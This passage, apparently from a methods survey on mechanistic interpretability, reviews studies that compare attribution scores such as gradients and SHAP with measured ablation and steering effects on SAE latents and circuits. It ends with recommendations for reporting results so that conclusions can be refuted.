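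For example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the discovery method FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient came close to predicting both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate their point.

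They also used each kind of score to choose a set of up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. The gradient did not reliably predict the effects of very strong steering. At five times a latent's maximum observed activation, the measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents.

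To average over prompts, we have to multiply each prompt's activation by its own gradient first. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 and its gradient is 1 on one prompt in ten, and both are 0 on the rest. The average activation is 1 and the average gradient is 0.1, so multiplying the averages predicts that ablation will lower the output score by 0.1. The correct average is 1, because the latent is active on the same prompts where the gradient is nonzero.

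Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report much weaker agreement. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the SAE latents of GPT-2 small, and used SHAP, IG and gradient times input to explain the probes. Then they steered 116 latents and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

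The sizes of the SHAP scores and the effects had a rank correlation of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. IG did about equally well. The signed scores had no significant correlation with the signed effects. For the neural network, the attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods can't replace an intervention.

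Their results are weaker evidence against SHAP itself. The attributions explained the probe, while the intervention changed GPT-2's next word. A latent can help the probe recognise sentiment without affecting what GPT-2 writes next. Guo and colleagues avoided this mismatch by taking the gradient of the same output they measured.

The averaging also explains much of the failure to predict signs. For the linear probe, a latent's average SHAP value is its probe weight times the difference between its average activations in the evaluation reviews and the background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the sign of this difference is largely random. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects. Scores for single sentences don't have this problem, but they also had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.14 with the signed effects of ablating active latents.

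In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether attribution identified the latents whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed latent scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 when they added a sentiment clause, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that deletion spreads small changes over many latents. The latents for a deleted word may also be inactive in the edited sentence, so attribution computed on that sentence could miss them.

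### Longer conversations

In a long conversation, even a small SAE produces too many active latents to inspect token by token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model). They used gradients to estimate how strongly each latent influences latents in later layers, and drew these influences as a graph. They compared these SAEs with ordinary ones and with a hybrid of the two.

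To check the graphs, they tested the 40 strongest connections in each graph, using 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. For each connection, they added a unit vector in the source latent's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target latent. They made 36,000 interventions across the three kinds of SAE. The sign of the change matched the prediction almost 100 percent of the time, and at least 95 percent of the time in every graph.

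The estimated and measured sizes agreed less well in longer conversations. Der and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear effects that build up over longer texts, but their design may also contribute. The estimate multiplies the effect of a unit change by the source latent's activation and averages over the tokens in its turn. The experiment always adds one unit at every token, so a longer turn receives a larger total change. The sizes could therefore differ even in a linear model, and longer conversations have more turns of different lengths. Der and colleagues tested only the 40 strongest connections, so the experiment can't reveal any that the gradients missed.

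### One circuit for many tasks

Removing a group of components can harm a model's performance on a task simply because the model needs them for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also tested circuits for consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same components recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

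They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 percent of parts with the highest attribution. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of these examples. They ablated the circuit on 200 other examples and compared the result with ablating the same number and type of random parts. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

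| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Both results were almost unavoidable in the two Gemma models, because their EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks and each model has only 26. Any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, and removing that many would probably ruin most tasks. A circuit of 22 blocks also leaves too few for a random control of the same number and type.

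The neuron circuits were specific, in that removing the neurons that recurred across a task's examples hurt that task much more than other tasks. IOI was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The circuits were not consistent, because the recurring neurons made up only a small part of what attribution selected on any one example. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

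The circuit found also depended heavily on the attribution method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Anyone who claims to have found "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to state the method and the kind of part used, and to test the circuit on other tasks.

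### Making a conclusion possible to overturn

"These ten heads store the locations of landmarks" is hard to refute because it's unclear what result would count against it. One new set of prompts could refute a more specific claim, such as "On new landmark prompts, patching these ten heads from a matched prompt lowers the Rome–Paris logit difference by at least half, and patching ten random heads from the same layers lowers it by less than a tenth."

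Other researchers can look for such a result if the report includes the following.

| What to report | What others can then do |
| --- | --- |
| Output score, prompts, baseline and replacement | Repeat the test with another defensible choice |
| Scores of all components, including low ones | Patch components that the study skipped |
| All measured effects, including controls and failures | Check whether the top of the ranking really beats the controls |
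| The selection rule and the smallest effect that counts, fixed in advance | Recognise a failed prediction |
| Any bound on missed effects, with its assumptions | Look for interactions that break the bound |
| The groups and unrelated tasks tested | Find an untested backup or a less specific effect |

If another attribution method gives a different ranking, the conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output score and divide the input into the same parts. The next step is to compare the methods' baselines and how each method defines an absent feature. Running each method with more steps or samples then shows how much of the difference is numerical error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between the methods, and an intervention can then test the components they rank differently.
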